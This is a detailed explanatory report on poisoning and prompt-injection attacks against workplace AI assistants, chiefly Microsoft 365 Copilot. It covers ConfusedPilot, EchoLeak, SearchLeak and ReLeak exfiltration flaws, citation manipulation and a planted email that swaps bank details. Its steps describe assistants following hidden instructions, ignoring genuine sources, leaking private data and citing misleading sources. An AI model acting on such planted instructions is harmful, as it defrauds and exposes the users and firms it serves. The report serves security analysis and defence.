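The attack took longer when Eve herself had narrower permissions, but it still worked. With five planted documents and 500 genuine ones, the answer changed after 336 seconds if she could open all the genuine documents, and after 587 seconds if she could open only half.

These figures measure how long Copilot took to change its answer. RoyChowdhury and colleagues didn't report what share of varied questions from ordinary users would have produced a false answer.

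### Deleted files and copied errors

Copilot searches an index of the drive, and the index lags behind the drive. After Eve deleted her memo, Copilot kept answering from it for about 42 seconds on average, with a dead link. If she kept the file and erased only the false text, Copilot kept using that text for about 74 seconds. The memo in this example had no added instruction, yet the sample reply gave only the false information. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that a false memo without such an instruction appears alongside the genuine one.

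Genuine confidential information remained available for longer. Copilot could still use a confidential document for about 164 seconds after its owner deleted it, and for about 183 seconds if the owner removed only the sensitive text. RoyChowdhury and colleagues use this finding to warn about files that someone shares by mistake and then withdraws, though they timed deletion and not the withdrawal of access.

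In the researchers' measurements, the planted text lingered on one product for little more than a minute. Some later accounts made the finding sound larger. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, listed as key findings that the attack affects all major RAG implementations and can persist after the malicious content is gone. Infosecurity Magazine's *New ConfusedPilot Attack Targets AI Systems with Data Poisoning* likewise warned that corrupted information "may linger in the system".

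An error lasts much longer once somebody copies it. Suppose Bob believes the false sales figures and puts them in a planning document, which he shares with his department. Even if Eve then deletes her memo, the figures remain in Bob's document. When a colleague asks about jacket sales the next week, Copilot can retrieve that document, written by an honest employee who doesn't know the figures are false. If the original reply also had no citation, an investigator may be unable to trace the figures back to Eve.

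Bob would have to make the copy while Eve's file still existed, because Copilot would not generate a new document from a deleted file. If Eve had only erased the text, Copilot would still generate one for about 39 seconds, until the index caught up. RoyChowdhury and colleagues confirmed that two of their attacks work in sequence, with the false answer first and the deletion afterwards. They did not measure how far an error spreads through an organisation, or how often a colleague notices and corrects it.

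### Success rates in test systems

The ConfusedPilot study left open how often planted text determines the answer, and researchers have mostly measured this on systems they built themselves. Zou and colleagues reported one of the highest rates, with the model giving the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. They planted five texts per question among 2,681,468 genuine ones, with no access to the genuine texts or the language model. However, their search returned only five passages per question, so the planted texts could fill every place and leave the model no genuine passage to weigh against them.

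Planting one text per question is a harder and more realistic test, since a clerk's colleague would attract attention by sharing five versions of the same bank notice. Chang and colleagues repeated Zou and colleagues' method on the same questions with a single text and got 58%. They used LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from 2023, so the number of texts may not explain the whole difference between the two results.

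*In RAG We Trust?* (2026) isolates the second hurdle by altering passages after the search has returned them. On questions the model could answer correctly from clean text, altering one passage fooled it 35.7% of the time, altering two 54.0%, and altering three 72.0%. In 418 control cases where the program found nothing to alter, the rate was 0.4%. The figure for three passages comes from only 105 cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 51.5% to 92.0%.

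"Fooled" seems to include cases where the model declined to answer as well as cases where it adopted the altered claim. With one, two and three altered passages, the model adopted the claim in 10.8%, 23.5% and 15.2% of cases and declined to answer in 34.8%, 46.0% and 62.9%. The difference matters more to the clerk than the total, because if the assistant declines, she loses only the few minutes it takes to look up the account number herself.

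A single planted text can improve its chances of influencing the answer by explaining why other documents contradict it. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes planted texts that mention the true answer and present it as outdated. A fake change-of-bank notice does the same by presenting the old account number as correct until recently, which makes genuine invoices with that number seem consistent with the notice. A model that always ignored such notices would give the clerk the wrong number whenever a supplier really had moved its account.

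*ToxicRAG* (2026) also limits the attacker to one planted document per question, and counts an attack as successful only if the assistant both retrieves and adopts the planted content. Its retrieval score may overstate how often the attack succeeds at retrieval, because it counts a hit when the search returns any planted document, even one written for a different question.

All these attacks assume that the attacker knows roughly what the victim will ask. *UniC-RAG* (2025) relaxes that assumption by using planted texts that each work for many questions. It reports that 100 such texts remained effective in collections of 3.7 million to 47.8 million genuine texts, whereas 100 texts made with Zou and colleagues' method could influence only about 100 questions. An attacker inside a company may have less need for such texts, because colleagues' questions are easier to predict than the general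 public's.

### Tests with email assistants

Chang and colleagues also tested a real mailbox from the Enron corpus, a public archive of the bankrupt American energy company's email. They had a language model write ten questions that the mailbox's owner might ask, and planted one email for each. The assistant could search the mailbox, look up contacts, send email and run programs.

In one of their tasks, the planted email tried to make the assistant send a message with a link to a phishing site. A simple version of the email reached the top five in 56% of cases. When the researchers put the same instruction directly into GPT-4o's context, it worked in 77% of runs. If the two hurdles were independent, about 43% of attacks would succeed from start to finish. The measured rate was 38%.

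Getting a planted email retrieved and getting the model to act on it are not always separate problems. GPT-4o-mini ran the attacker's program in 4% of runs when the bare instruction was already in its context, but in 26% when search retrieved an email with tuned opening words before the instruction. The words that got the email retrieved seem to have also made the model more likely to follow the instruction.

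The attacker's goal also made a large difference. GPT-4o gave the attacker's chosen answer in only 2% to 16% of runs, although the planted email reached the top results every time. But that answer was a bare "yes" to any question, including requests for a summary, which made it easy to ignore. A believable account number might succeed more often. When the planted email told the assistant to email all of the user's contacts, GPT-4o complied in 92% to 99% of runs, perhaps because such assistants routinely send email.

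GPT-4o working alone ran the attacker's program in 2% to 4% of runs, but the rate rose to as much as 80% when one agent delegated tasks to others. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent that ran the program trusted the request from another agent and never saw the email that prompted it.

In *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft and its partners built a simulated email assistant and invited the public to try to make it send an unauthorised message by emailing it. The 839 participants made 461,640 attempts, using 208,095 distinct texts. In two of the four levels, the planted email always reached the model. In the other two, it reached the model only if it was among the ten emails that a search returned for a question about a named project or a budget, and some teams wrote their subject lines to match the question.

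About 29,000 of the distinct texts (roughly 14%) triggered the unauthorised message, and about 3,000 (roughly 1.4%) did so without being detected by the defences. Failed attempts carried no penalty, so participants had little reason to hold back weak ones, which may partly explain the low second figure. They also knew which defences they faced. Abdelnabi and colleagues later modelled 500 new attacks on the successful ones, of which 90 worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against the stronger GPT-5.2. Even the lower rate could be enough for an attacker who can send hundreds of emails, since only one has to work.

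### Live products and test systems

The table sets the main results side by side. The percentages measure different outcomes, so they don't form a ranking.

| Study | Genuine material | Planted material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 2,681,468 texts | 5 texts per question | 97% gave the false answer |
| Chang and colleagues, search only | 11 collections, 26,000 to 8.8 million documents | 1 tuned text per question | Near 100% reached the top five in most collections |
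| Chang and colleagues, false fact | About 2.7 million documents | 1 text per question | 58% gave the false answer |
| Chang and colleagues, mailbox | One Enron user's email | 1 email per question | 2% to 16% gave the fixed answer (GPT-4o) |
| *In RAG We Trust?* | Passages already retrieved | 1, 2 or 3 altered passages | 35.7%, 54.0% or 72.0% fooled |
| RoyChowdhury and colleagues | 100 to 500 related documents | 1 to 50 documents | Live Copilot's answer changed after 74 to 406 seconds |

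Only the last row comes from a workplace assistant that companies were using at the time. RoyChowdhury and colleagues say that they attacked Copilot with its security mechanisms in place, and that a few fixed sentences worked without being tailored to a particular question. Microsoft has had two years to change the product since then. The other evidence from live products is a few single demonstrations, such as one in which Zenity Labs got Copilot to give out false bank details, and the vulnerability CVE-2025-32711, which Microsoft registered for an injection that arrived by email. These show that planted content can clear both hurdles in a commercial assistant, but not how often it does.

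Researchers can inspect the search results and the reply separately in a laboratory system, but someone who plants a file in a live product normally sees only the reply and its links. An outside tester would therefore struggle to tell why a planted file had no effect. Suppose the file is a forged notice with a false account number, and Copilot still gives a clerk the right number. The search may have missed the notice, a filter may have removed it, or the model may have read it and used the number in the contract instead. The vendor can use its own records to tell which happened. This matters to a customer because a notice that the search missed this time may surface when the next clerk words the question differently.

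## How planted content turns access into a data leak

A planted email can change what the clerk reads, but it can also make the assistant collect information she is allowed to see and send it to the email's sender. Security researchers call this exfiltration, the removal of data without permission. The sender has no login and can't see the clerk's screen, so he needs the assistant to find the data and get it out of the company.

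### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named the capabilities that make this theft possible when one system combines them:

- access to private data, such as the clerk's mail and files
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images can reach the model
- a channel out, meaning some way to communicate with the outside world that could carry data to the attacker

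Simon Willison is the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection". His argument starts from the missing boundary between instructions and data.

The channels an assistant can leak data through are easy to overlook because they need not involve sending email. Willison includes any tool that can make a web request, load an image or offer a link for the user to click, since a request to an outside server can carry a few words of stolen text.

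Johann Rehberger, the security researcher behind the blog Embrace The Red, pointed out in a 2026 conference talk that Copilot meets the first two conditions by default. In his write-up, *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, he argues that vendors can realistically control only the channel out, which is why most fixes focus on it.

### One email, with and without each condition

Suppose a stranger emails the accounts clerk about payment terms for new suppliers. The email also contains an instruction for the assistant to look up the largest payment awaiting approval and report it to a server the stranger controls.

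1. The email lands in the clerk's mailbox, where she leaves it unopened.
2. On Thursday she asks the assistant what terms the company offers new suppliers. The search returns the company's policy and the stranger's email, and both go into the context.
3. The model follows the instruction. It searches again with the clerk's rights and finds a payment of $40,000 to a building contractor, due on Friday.
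4. The assistant's reply triggers a request to the stranger's server that contains the amount and the contractor's name. The clerk sees a sensible answer about payment terms.

Step 3 yields nothing worth stealing if the assistant has no access to private data. With CoSnitch, a flaw in Microsoft's consumer assistant Copilot Personal, the data at risk depended on what the victim had shared or connected. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, the security company Varonis could at first take only what a victim had shared with Copilot in their sessions, but could also reach Gmail, Drive or a calendar once the victim connected them. Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* therefore advises users to give connected apps as few permissions as possible.

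If the company switched on Microsoft's rule against outside email, the stranger's instruction would not reach the model in step 2. SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability* warns that such controls may make Copilot less useful. An outsider could also still put an instruction in a web page.

Without a channel out, the first three steps would still happen. The $40,000 payment might appear in the clerk's answer and look odd there, but she was entitled to see it. No copy would leave the company unless she provided the channel herself by forwarding the answer or clicking a link that carried the data out.

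The chance of a leak is again a product:

$$P(\text{leak})=P(\text{read})\times P(\text{found}\mid\text{read})\times P(\text{out}\mid\text{found})$$

Here "read" means that the planted text reaches the model, "found" that the model follows its instructions and finds private data, and "out" that the data reaches the attacker. Removing any one condition makes the whole product zero, while a filter only makes a factor smaller. Willison complains that vendors advertise filters that catch 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security. If a filter misses 5% of malicious emails and the attacker sends 20, the chance that at least one gets past is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. This assumes that the emails pass or fail independently, which near-copies of one message would not.

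The test applies only to leaks. A forged bank notice or a false alert in an email summary can do harm without a channel for sending data out, because the harm comes from what the reader believes.

### Disclosed flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Researchers have repeatedly found all three conditions in Copilot. The best-known case is EchoLeak, which Aim Security made public in June 2025. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes an attacker sending an email on a subject staff were likely to ask about, such as leave of absence. When the victim asked Copilot about that subject, Copilot found the email, gathered sensitive information from earlier chats and sent it to the attacker.

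Exploiting Rehberger's flaw, CVE-2026-24299, required a shared document instead of an email. In one demonstration, the victim opened the document in Word and typed a greeting to Copilot, which then fetched an unrelated email and leaked its contents.

In the SearchLeak attack, the attacker's instruction came with a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Varonis researcher Taler (2026) says in *SearchLeak* that a single click was enough to start Copilot searching the victim's mailbox and files. A rule against outside email wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the attacker could send the link through any chat service.

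The newest case comes from the EchoLeak team, now part of the network-security company Cato Networks. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced three more leaks on 3 December 2026. Each leak worked independently of the others, so an attacker who found one channel closed could try another.

| Flaw and severity score | What the attacker could reach | What the user had to do | Reported and repaired | Known exploitation |
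|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), 9.3 | Sensitive material in Copilot's context, including earlier chats | Ask Copilot about a subject covered in the email | Reported January 2025; repaired by 11 June 2025 | None, according to Microsoft |
| CVE-2026-24299, 5.3 | Email, Teams messages and other data open to the user | Use Copilot with a malicious shared document | Reported 16 October 2025; repaired 5 March 2026 | None, according to the US agency CISA |
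| SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), 6.5 | Email, including security codes; calendar; SharePoint and OneDrive files | Click one link | No report date in Varonis's account; repaired by 4 June 2026 | None, according to Microsoft |
| ReLeak (three flaws), 8.6 for one of them | Email, documents and financial information open to the user | Make an ordinary request that led Copilot to process the email | Reported 29 July to 20 August 2026; repaired 17 September to 15 November 2026 | Cato knew of no affected customers |

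In all four cases, Microsoft's existing filters and link controls failed to stop the researchers.

The dates suggest that Microsoft has become somewhat quicker at fixing flaws. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, dated Aim's report to January, so Aim waited five months or a little less for a repair. Rehberger waited 140 days. For ReLeak, the reporting dates in Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* imply that no repair took longer than 109 days. But five flaws are too few to establish a trend, and some are harder to fix than others.

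In EchoLeak and ReLeak, which researchers call "zero-click" attacks, the victim has to use Copilot but doesn't have to open the email, follow a link or approve anything. Rehberger also describes the final form of his attack as zero-click, while the official record, MITRE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), lists user interaction as required. The two descriptions are compatible if ordinary use of the assistant counts as interaction.

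### Reading the severity scores

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw from 0 to 10 by how easily an attacker can exploit it and how much harm that would cause. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives EchoLeak a CVSS score of 9.3 and rates it critical. The flaw Rehberger reported scored only 5.3, even though it could reach anything the victim could read.

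Despite its low score, Microsoft rated the loss of confidentiality from CVE-2026-24299 "high", as it did for SearchLeak. CVE-2026-24299 scored 5.3 and SearchLeak 6.5 only because Microsoft judged Rehberger's attack more complex to carry out. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* reports that the US National Vulnerability Database gave SearchLeak 7.5 instead. Microsoft's inputs would also produce 7.5 if the attack required no action from the user, so the two bodies may have disagreed about how much the click matters.

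Microsoft also rated SearchLeak "critical" on its own scale, despite the middling CVSS score. A security team that prioritizes fixes by CVSS score alone could put a leak of the chief executive's mailbox well down its list.

### What "not exploited" means

All of these leaks were demonstrations by researchers. exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), which reproduces Microsoft's EchoLeak notice, lists the flaw as not exploited, and Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists SearchLeak the same way.

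Such entries record what the vendor or agency knew at the time. CISA assessed Rehberger's flaw two days after it was published, and Microsoft has not revised its SearchLeak notice since the day it was released. A victim would also have had little reason to report anything. Aim got Copilot to leave the malicious email out of its references, much as Eve hid her memo in the ConfusedPilot study, so the victim would have seen an ordinary answer that didn't mention the email.

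Rehberger also found a problem in Copilot's long-term memory, which stores facts about a user for later conversations. A planted document could add an entry that made Copilot leak passwords and codes the user typed in afterwards, until somebody deleted the entry. Microsoft told him that it had fixed this in December 2025. But in April 2026 Microsoft's documentation still said that the audit log does not record changes to memory, and Rehberger objected that a feature that is on by default should have such a record. Without one, a company would find it hard to check whether anyone had tampered with an employee's assistant.

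None of this is evidence of undetected thefts. The attacks took skilled researchers some effort to build, and a criminal who wants a company's email may still find it easier to steal a password.

### Other vendors' assistants

Aim warned that its technique might work against other AI applications, and similar leaks were already common. Willison's list of affected products begins with ChatGPT in April 2023 and includes Google Bard, Amazon Q, Slack, Mistral's Le Chat, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude app for iOS. He says vendors fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by closing the channel the data left through.

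A 2025 entry in Willison's collection *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* covers a later case involving Antigravity, Google's programming tool. The security firm PromptArmor showed that a poisoned web page could make the tool gather login credentials and code from a programmer's workspace and send them to a malicious site. In 2026, Rewterz published *Critical Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Expose Data* in the same month as its notice of a flaw in a Claude extension that exposed Gmail and Drive data.

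These cases don't show which vendor's product is safest, because researchers examine popular products more often and vendors differ in how much they publish about flaws on their own servers.

A customer can also assemble the three conditions from separate products. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools, and Willison's example is GitHub's own MCP connector. It could read private code and public issues, which anyone can file, and then publish what it found in a pull request, a proposed change that others can see. An accounts department might do something similar by connecting an assistant that reads mail to a separate tool that posts updates to suppliers. Even if each vendor had fixed every known flaw in its own product, the combination would still be able to send data out.

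### What a patch settles

Microsoft says it has "fully mitigated" SearchLeak, that customers need do nothing, and that it published the notice for transparency. This deserves some weight because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so one repair protects every customer at once, whereas companies can take months to update software on their own machines. Rehberger, who criticises the product sharply, thanked Microsoft's security team and confirmed that his findings no longer worked.

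However, "fully mitigated" refers only to the reported route. After the repair, Copilot still reads strangers' emails and searches the clerk's files, and any new feature may create another way to leak data. Rehberger's leak depended on a preview feature that he first noticed in September or October 2025, months after Microsoft repaired EchoLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since their first discovery. Cato sells AI security products and benefits from that conclusion, but its team did find three new routes in a product that Microsoft had been hardening for more than a year.

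Between EchoLeak and SearchLeak, Microsoft disclosed at least six other flaws, besides Rehberger's, that could expose information through its Copilot products. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) and CIRCL's *CVE-2026-24307* (2026) each record one with a score of 9.3, GCVE's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) records one in the Android app, and Rewterz reported three more in May 2026. The count is a poor measure of whether Copilot is getting less safe, because Microsoft has chosen to publish flaws it could have repaired quietly and more people are looking for them. The short public descriptions also don't establish that every flaw involved planted content.

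Researchers disagree about what customers should do in the meantime. Willison thinks they should avoid combining the three conditions. In People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*, Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, compares keeping sensitive data away from AI agents to Whac-a-Mole. He would concentrate on detecting misuse quickly, on the assumption that agents will find the data. Zenity sells this kind of product. *EchoLeak*, an academic case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025), recommends several layers of defence, including least privilege and access rules based on where content came from.

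Willison's advice is hard to apply to a workplace assistant, because companies buy it to read their files and the mail that outsiders send them. The remaining option is to restrict how the assistant can send data out. Rehberger says that Google's and OpenAI's assistants open a web address on their own only if it already appears in a public search index. An attacker can't easily get a new address containing the clerk's $40,000 payment into such an index. Rehberger says that this measure limits large thefts, though small amounts of data could still escape, and he doubted that Copilot had adopted it. It also wouldn't stop data from leaving by email if the assistant can send messages for the clerk, which is a feature the customer wanted.

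## How citations lend authority to planted content

Even if a company blocks every route by which its assistant could send data out, its accounts clerk will still read the assistant's answers and act on them. If an answer contains a criminal's account number, the citation beside it is her best chance of noticing the fraud. But the same model writes the number and chooses the citation, so planted text can influence both.

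### From marker to link

Zenity Labs' *Phantom References in Microsoft Copilot*, published on 11 August 2024, describes how Copilot produced citations at the time. Two of the company's researchers, Tamir Ishay Sharbat and Gal Malka, read the traffic between the Copilot app and Microsoft's servers. Each message contained the text that the user would see, with references formatted as links, and a hidden version in which each reference was just a number inside a short marker. The number gave a source's position in the list of sources that Copilot had processed for that question, and the app displayed a link to that source.

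Suppose the clerk asks for the supplier's bank details and the search returns three items:

1. the supplier's contract, which gives an account ending in 4417
2. an invoice from March, which gives the same account
3. an email that arrived this morning, which gives an account ending in 9082

The model writes that the account ends in 4417 and adds the marker for item 1. The app looks up item 1 and shows a link to the contract. Now suppose the model writes 9082 and adds the same marker. The app looks up item 1 again and shows the same link. For a list of $n$ items and a marker with the number $k$, a link appears whenever

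$$1\le k\le n$$

This condition doesn't depend on the sentence or the contents of item $k$. The step that makes the link doesn't compare the two, so somebody would have to do that to find out whether the contract supports the sentence.

The clerk can tell from a working link that the item exists, that she has permission to open it, and that it was available to the model when it wrote the answer. The link doesn't show whether the model took the account number from that item or from another one in the list.

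The model contributes little to a citation link beyond choosing its number. *Living off Microsoft Copilot* (2024), the slides from Zenity's talk at the Black Hat security conference, states that the details of each reference go straight to the app and that the model sees none of them. A link showing the contract's name therefore looks like the result of a careful lookup, even though the model may have written only a "1".

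Sharbat and Malka tested how freely they could move the citation markers. They asked Copilot a question for which it found several web sources but cited only one. When they asked it to show the others as well, it did. They then manipulated the reply itself and could still attach references from the context to it. According to Zenity Labs, this works for files, emails and websites, as long as Copilot has already put the item in the context. The tests show that a reference is only loosely tied to its sentence, but they do not yet show that an outsider can exploit this, because the researchers typed the requests themselves. The tests also describe the product as it was in 2024, and Microsoft may have changed the format since.

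When Copilot cites a file from a Microsoft system, the file's sensitivity label also appears in the chat, goes into the audit log and can trigger data-loss prevention rules. A misplaced citation marker could therefore give text the wrong label. If the contract is confidential, the attacker's account number might appear next to the contract's "Confidential" label. The reverse error, in which text from a confidential file appears under a harmless file's label, would matter more to a security team.

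Citations can mislead even without an attacker, because one citation often follows a sentence that makes two claims. For example, an assistant might answer "Invoices are payable within 30 days to the account ending in 9082" and link to the contract. The contract sets a 30-day term, and a clerk who opens it and finds that term may well stop reading without checking the account number.

### Three ways a citation can mislead

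MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by an American research organisation, added technique AML.T0067 in March 2025. It covers attacks that alter the parts of a reply that make it look trustworthy, including the tone, links, recommended next steps, details shown about retrieved documents, and citations. Citations have their own entry, AML.T0067.000, with three variants: a wrong citation, an invented one, and a correct citation of data that the attacker supplied.

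MITRE grades both techniques "demonstrated", which is lower than the "realized" grade it gives impersonation, an older trick in which the attacker poses as a trusted person. The lower grade fits the evidence, since the case study behind the citation entry is a researchers' exercise, not a crime.

With a wrong citation, the clerk reads that the account ends in 9082 and sees a link to the genuine contract, which lists an account ending in 4417. The fraud fails if she opens the contract, reads as far as the payment clause, and compares the numbers. If she only wants to check that she has the right supplier, the first page will reassure her. The link could also lead to a genuine document with no account number, such as a delivery schedule. She would then find nothing to contradict the answer, and might assume that the number is on a page she skipped.

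A wrong citation would also mislead anyone who investigated afterwards, because the link would take them to a contract that nobody had altered. A log of everything Copilot retrieved for the question would be a better place to start, since it should include the morning's email even if the answer didn't cite it.

An invented citation names a source that doesn't exist. The answer might, for example, attribute the number to a "supplier master record, updated 3 March". Sharbat and Malka found that a citation marker in Copilot worked only for items in the context, so the invented record should have no link of its own. The clerk would see a plausible title with nothing to click, or would click the nearest link and open an item with a different name.

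An attacker can make an invented source more convincing by planting an item with a passage laid out so that the model takes it for another document. MITRE lists this as a separate technique, AML.T0071. The attacker may be able to supply the false document's title, author and date. If the app still takes its links from the real list of retrieved items, the title in the answer won't match the title of the item that opens, which gives the user a reason to be suspicious. Administrators can't delete the false document directly, because it exists only as part of the email that contains it.

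Language models also make up references without an attacker, so a clerk who can't find the cited master record doesn't have proof of fraud. But she has no source for the account number either, and she shouldn't pay into that account.

In the third variant, the citation is accurate. The answer gives an account number ending in 9082 and links to the email containing it. The clerk opens the email, carefully compares the digits, and finds that they match. This check would expose a wrong citation, but here it makes the fraud more convincing.

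A sender's displayed name is weak evidence that a message is genuine. Black Hat's slides illustrate this with a real and a fake employee, both called Kris Smith. An outsider could send a Teams message under a colleague's name, and in 2024 Copilot read such messages without distinguishing them from internal ones. According to Zenity Labs, it did this even when the recipient had not accepted the message. The sender's address might still reveal a planted message, but not if the thief has taken over the supplier's own mailbox.

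This variant doesn't require an injection, since a forged notice containing no instructions is enough. Copilot would then be working as designed. More accurate citations would eliminate the other two variants but not this one.

Zenity contributed the technique to MITRE's catalogue, but their definitions differ in one respect. Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS* describes the third variant as the right citation for "the wrong data", whereas MITRE refers to data that the adversary provided. These are usually the same, but an honest contract that lists a closed account is wrong data that no adversary provided, and an attacker's email can contain true statements.

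An attacker can also try to make the assistant omit the citation, as Eve did with her memo. Readers can at least see that a citation is missing, which they can't do when the assistant gives a borrowed one.

### The demonstration of August 2024

Zenity's researchers combined these elements at Black Hat in August 2024. MITRE catalogues the exercise as "Financial Transaction Hijacking with M365 Copilot as an Insider", case AML.CS0026, and breaks it into steps.

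The researchers first established that Copilot indexed every email that reached an inbox, including those the recipient never opened. They also probed Copilot and learned from its replies how it separates the parts of a prompt. They then wrote the email in two parts. One part, much like the planted texts of Zou and colleagues, paired a likely question with a false answer. The question was about the bank details of an invented supplier called TechCorp Solutions, and the answer named an account at a Swiss bank. The other part contained instructions to the model, which the researchers developed by trial and error on a separate instance of Copilot and hid from the human recipient.

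The victim receives the attacker's email but doesn't open it. Later, while preparing a transfer, she asks Copilot for TechCorp's bank details. The search returns the email along with any genuine material. The model treats the planted passage as an extract from a real document, follows the instruction to disregard the other results, and replies with the attacker's account number and a citation. The email stays in the mailbox, so the same thing can happen the next time she asks.

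TechTarget's *Zenity CTO on dangers of Microsoft Copilot prompt injections* (2024) describes the talk that Zenity's Michael Bargury previewed for the publication. It agrees with MITRE on the two main points, that the victim did not have to open the email and that Copilot replaced one set of bank details with another. No money moved, and in MITRE's last step the loss occurs only "if the victim follows through" with the transfer.

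Zenity's researchers set out to control the citations because they regarded them as an obstacle. On one of their Black Hat slides, they show malicious emails beside genuine search results and note that references enable detection. A user who saw an unfamiliar email among the sources might become suspicious. On the next slide, they add with some irony that of course everyone checks references 100% of the time. So they thought citations were a real defence, but one that depends on users checking them.

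Zenity Labs counted ten security mechanisms in Copilot and reported that none of them prevented the attack. The demonstration shows that one email could change both the number and its apparent source in a product that companies were using. Zenity Labs did not report how many attempts the researchers needed, or how often the attack worked when users phrased the question in their own way, so the attack's reliability is unclear.

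### Where the link led

Published accounts disagree about which item the false answer cited. Zenity has described the result similarly each time. Its *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* (2024) lists a video in which Copilot changes banking information "while keeping original file references for trustworthiness", and its later article on the MITRE catalogue mentions "legitimate-looking files". Two outside accounts are consistent with this. Dark Reading's *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers* reported that Bargury could swap the account number without changing any of the reference information, and Willison's *living off microsoft copilot* described a video in which the attacker's information appears beside an incorrect reference to a source document. In this version, the false answer cited the wrong source.

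Lazzaro (2024) gave a different version in her Fortune article, *Microsoft’s AI Copilot can be weaponized as an ‘automated phishing machine’*. She wrote that Copilot brings up the malicious email itself and presents it as a trusted source, which would mean that Copilot correctly cited the attacker's content in the exercise. MITRE's steps seem at first to support her. According to the catalogue, the planted instruction was for the model to rely on the email alone and refer to it with the first marker.

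Both accounts could be right, because a marker is only a position in a list. If a genuine file came first in the search results, an instruction to cite the email with the first marker would produce a link to that file, whatever the instruction called it. The model would draw on the email, but the user would see the file's name. The link more likely led to the genuine file, since Lazzaro wrote that she had followed the conference remotely, through videos and slides, and her sentence is mainly about where the false number came from. Some doubt remains because neither MITRE's record nor the text of the slides gives the order of the list.

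The check the clerk would need depends on where the link leads. If it leads to the genuine file, she can catch the fraud by comparing the account numbers, without knowing anything about email security. If it leads to the attacker's email, the numbers match and she has to judge the sender. Training that teaches only one of these checks would leave staff vulnerable to the other version of the fraud.

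### Microsoft's response and later tests

Microsoft responded in general terms in August 2024. PromptRiskDB's *Citations*, a page that republishes MITRE's case summary, quotes the company as saying it was "investigating these reports" and improving its systems to identify and mitigate such threats. Lazzaro reported that Microsoft's head of AI incident detection and response told Wired the company appreciated Bargury's work and was cooperating with him to fix the problems. Bargury called working with Microsoft a very positive experience, but he was less happy that customers could not monitor Copilot properly without buying another Microsoft product.

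Bargury did not expect a fix to last. According to Zenity Labs, once Microsoft blocked the researchers' exact wording, finding a replacement would take a few hours at most. A year later, Bargury claimed to have been right. He wrote in his notes for the next Black Hat talk, *Pwn the Enterprise*, that the previous year's attacks still worked on Copilot and that this time the team had attacked through the calendar instead of email. The team also reproduced the bank-details attack on Google's Gemini, which gave the attacker's routing details when a user asked for a vendor's. SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation* covered the same demonstrations, which also included attacks on ChatGPT, Cursor and Salesforce Einstein.

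"Still work" is a broad claim. One Copilot demonstration in the notes ended with a phishing message, and the false bank details came from Gemini. The notes are therefore good evidence that a stranger's message could still take control of Copilot's answers in 2025, but weaker evidence that it could still make Copilot cite a genuine file for a false number.

Microsoft has since said that it has deployed mitigations against prompt injection in Copilot and continues to deploy more. The statement appeared in an article about a related abuse, in which companies hid instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on the web. Clicking a button sent the user's assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft found over 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

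The article documents attempts outside the laboratory to influence which sources an assistant treats as credible, though they were made by businesses looking for customers, not thieves seeking bank details. The method may also be harder to notice than a borrowed citation. Once an assistant's memory lists a company as trustworthy, later answers can favour that company and cite its pages accurately, with no planted instruction near the question.

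Microsoft's assurance is about prompt injection in general, so it is weak evidence about whether a Copilot answer today could still display the contract beside the number ending in 9082.

### False alerts in email summaries

A summary of a single email hardly needs a citation, because the user has just chosen the email. The summary instead gets its authority from the panel it appears in. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, published on 12 March 2026, describes how an email's sender could use that panel to deliver a warning that looked as if it came from Microsoft. This attack falls under MITRE's broader technique, AML.T0067, because the attacker manipulates the layout and the suggested next step rather than a citation.

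The security company tested three places where a user can ask Copilot to summarise an email, and they behaved differently:

- The "Summarize" button in Outlook detected the simplest attempt and refused to comply. In other tests it sometimes produced a normal summary and sometimes let fragments of the planted content through.
- The Copilot chat pane in Outlook was more cautious and mostly ignored the planted instructions or refused to follow them, although with some email programs it complied.
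- Copilot in Teams was the most cooperative. It was more likely to give a normal summary and then add the attacker's text at the end.

Permiso did not publish the number of attempts for each interface, so this ranking is based on impressions rather than measured rates. All three interfaces are called Copilot, and an employee who sees one refuse a suspicious email could reasonably assume that the others would too. She could also get a refusal in Outlook, try again in Teams because she still wants her summary, and receive one with the attacker's addition.

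In the most worrying demonstration, the summary began with an ordinary account of the email. The next section called for action, with a warning about a sign-in from an unknown device and a link for securing the account. The recipient would see nothing odd in the email itself, because an attacker can hide the instructions from a human reader while leaving them in the text the model receives. Permiso noted that another group, 0DIN, had documented a similar false warning in summaries by Google's Gemini.

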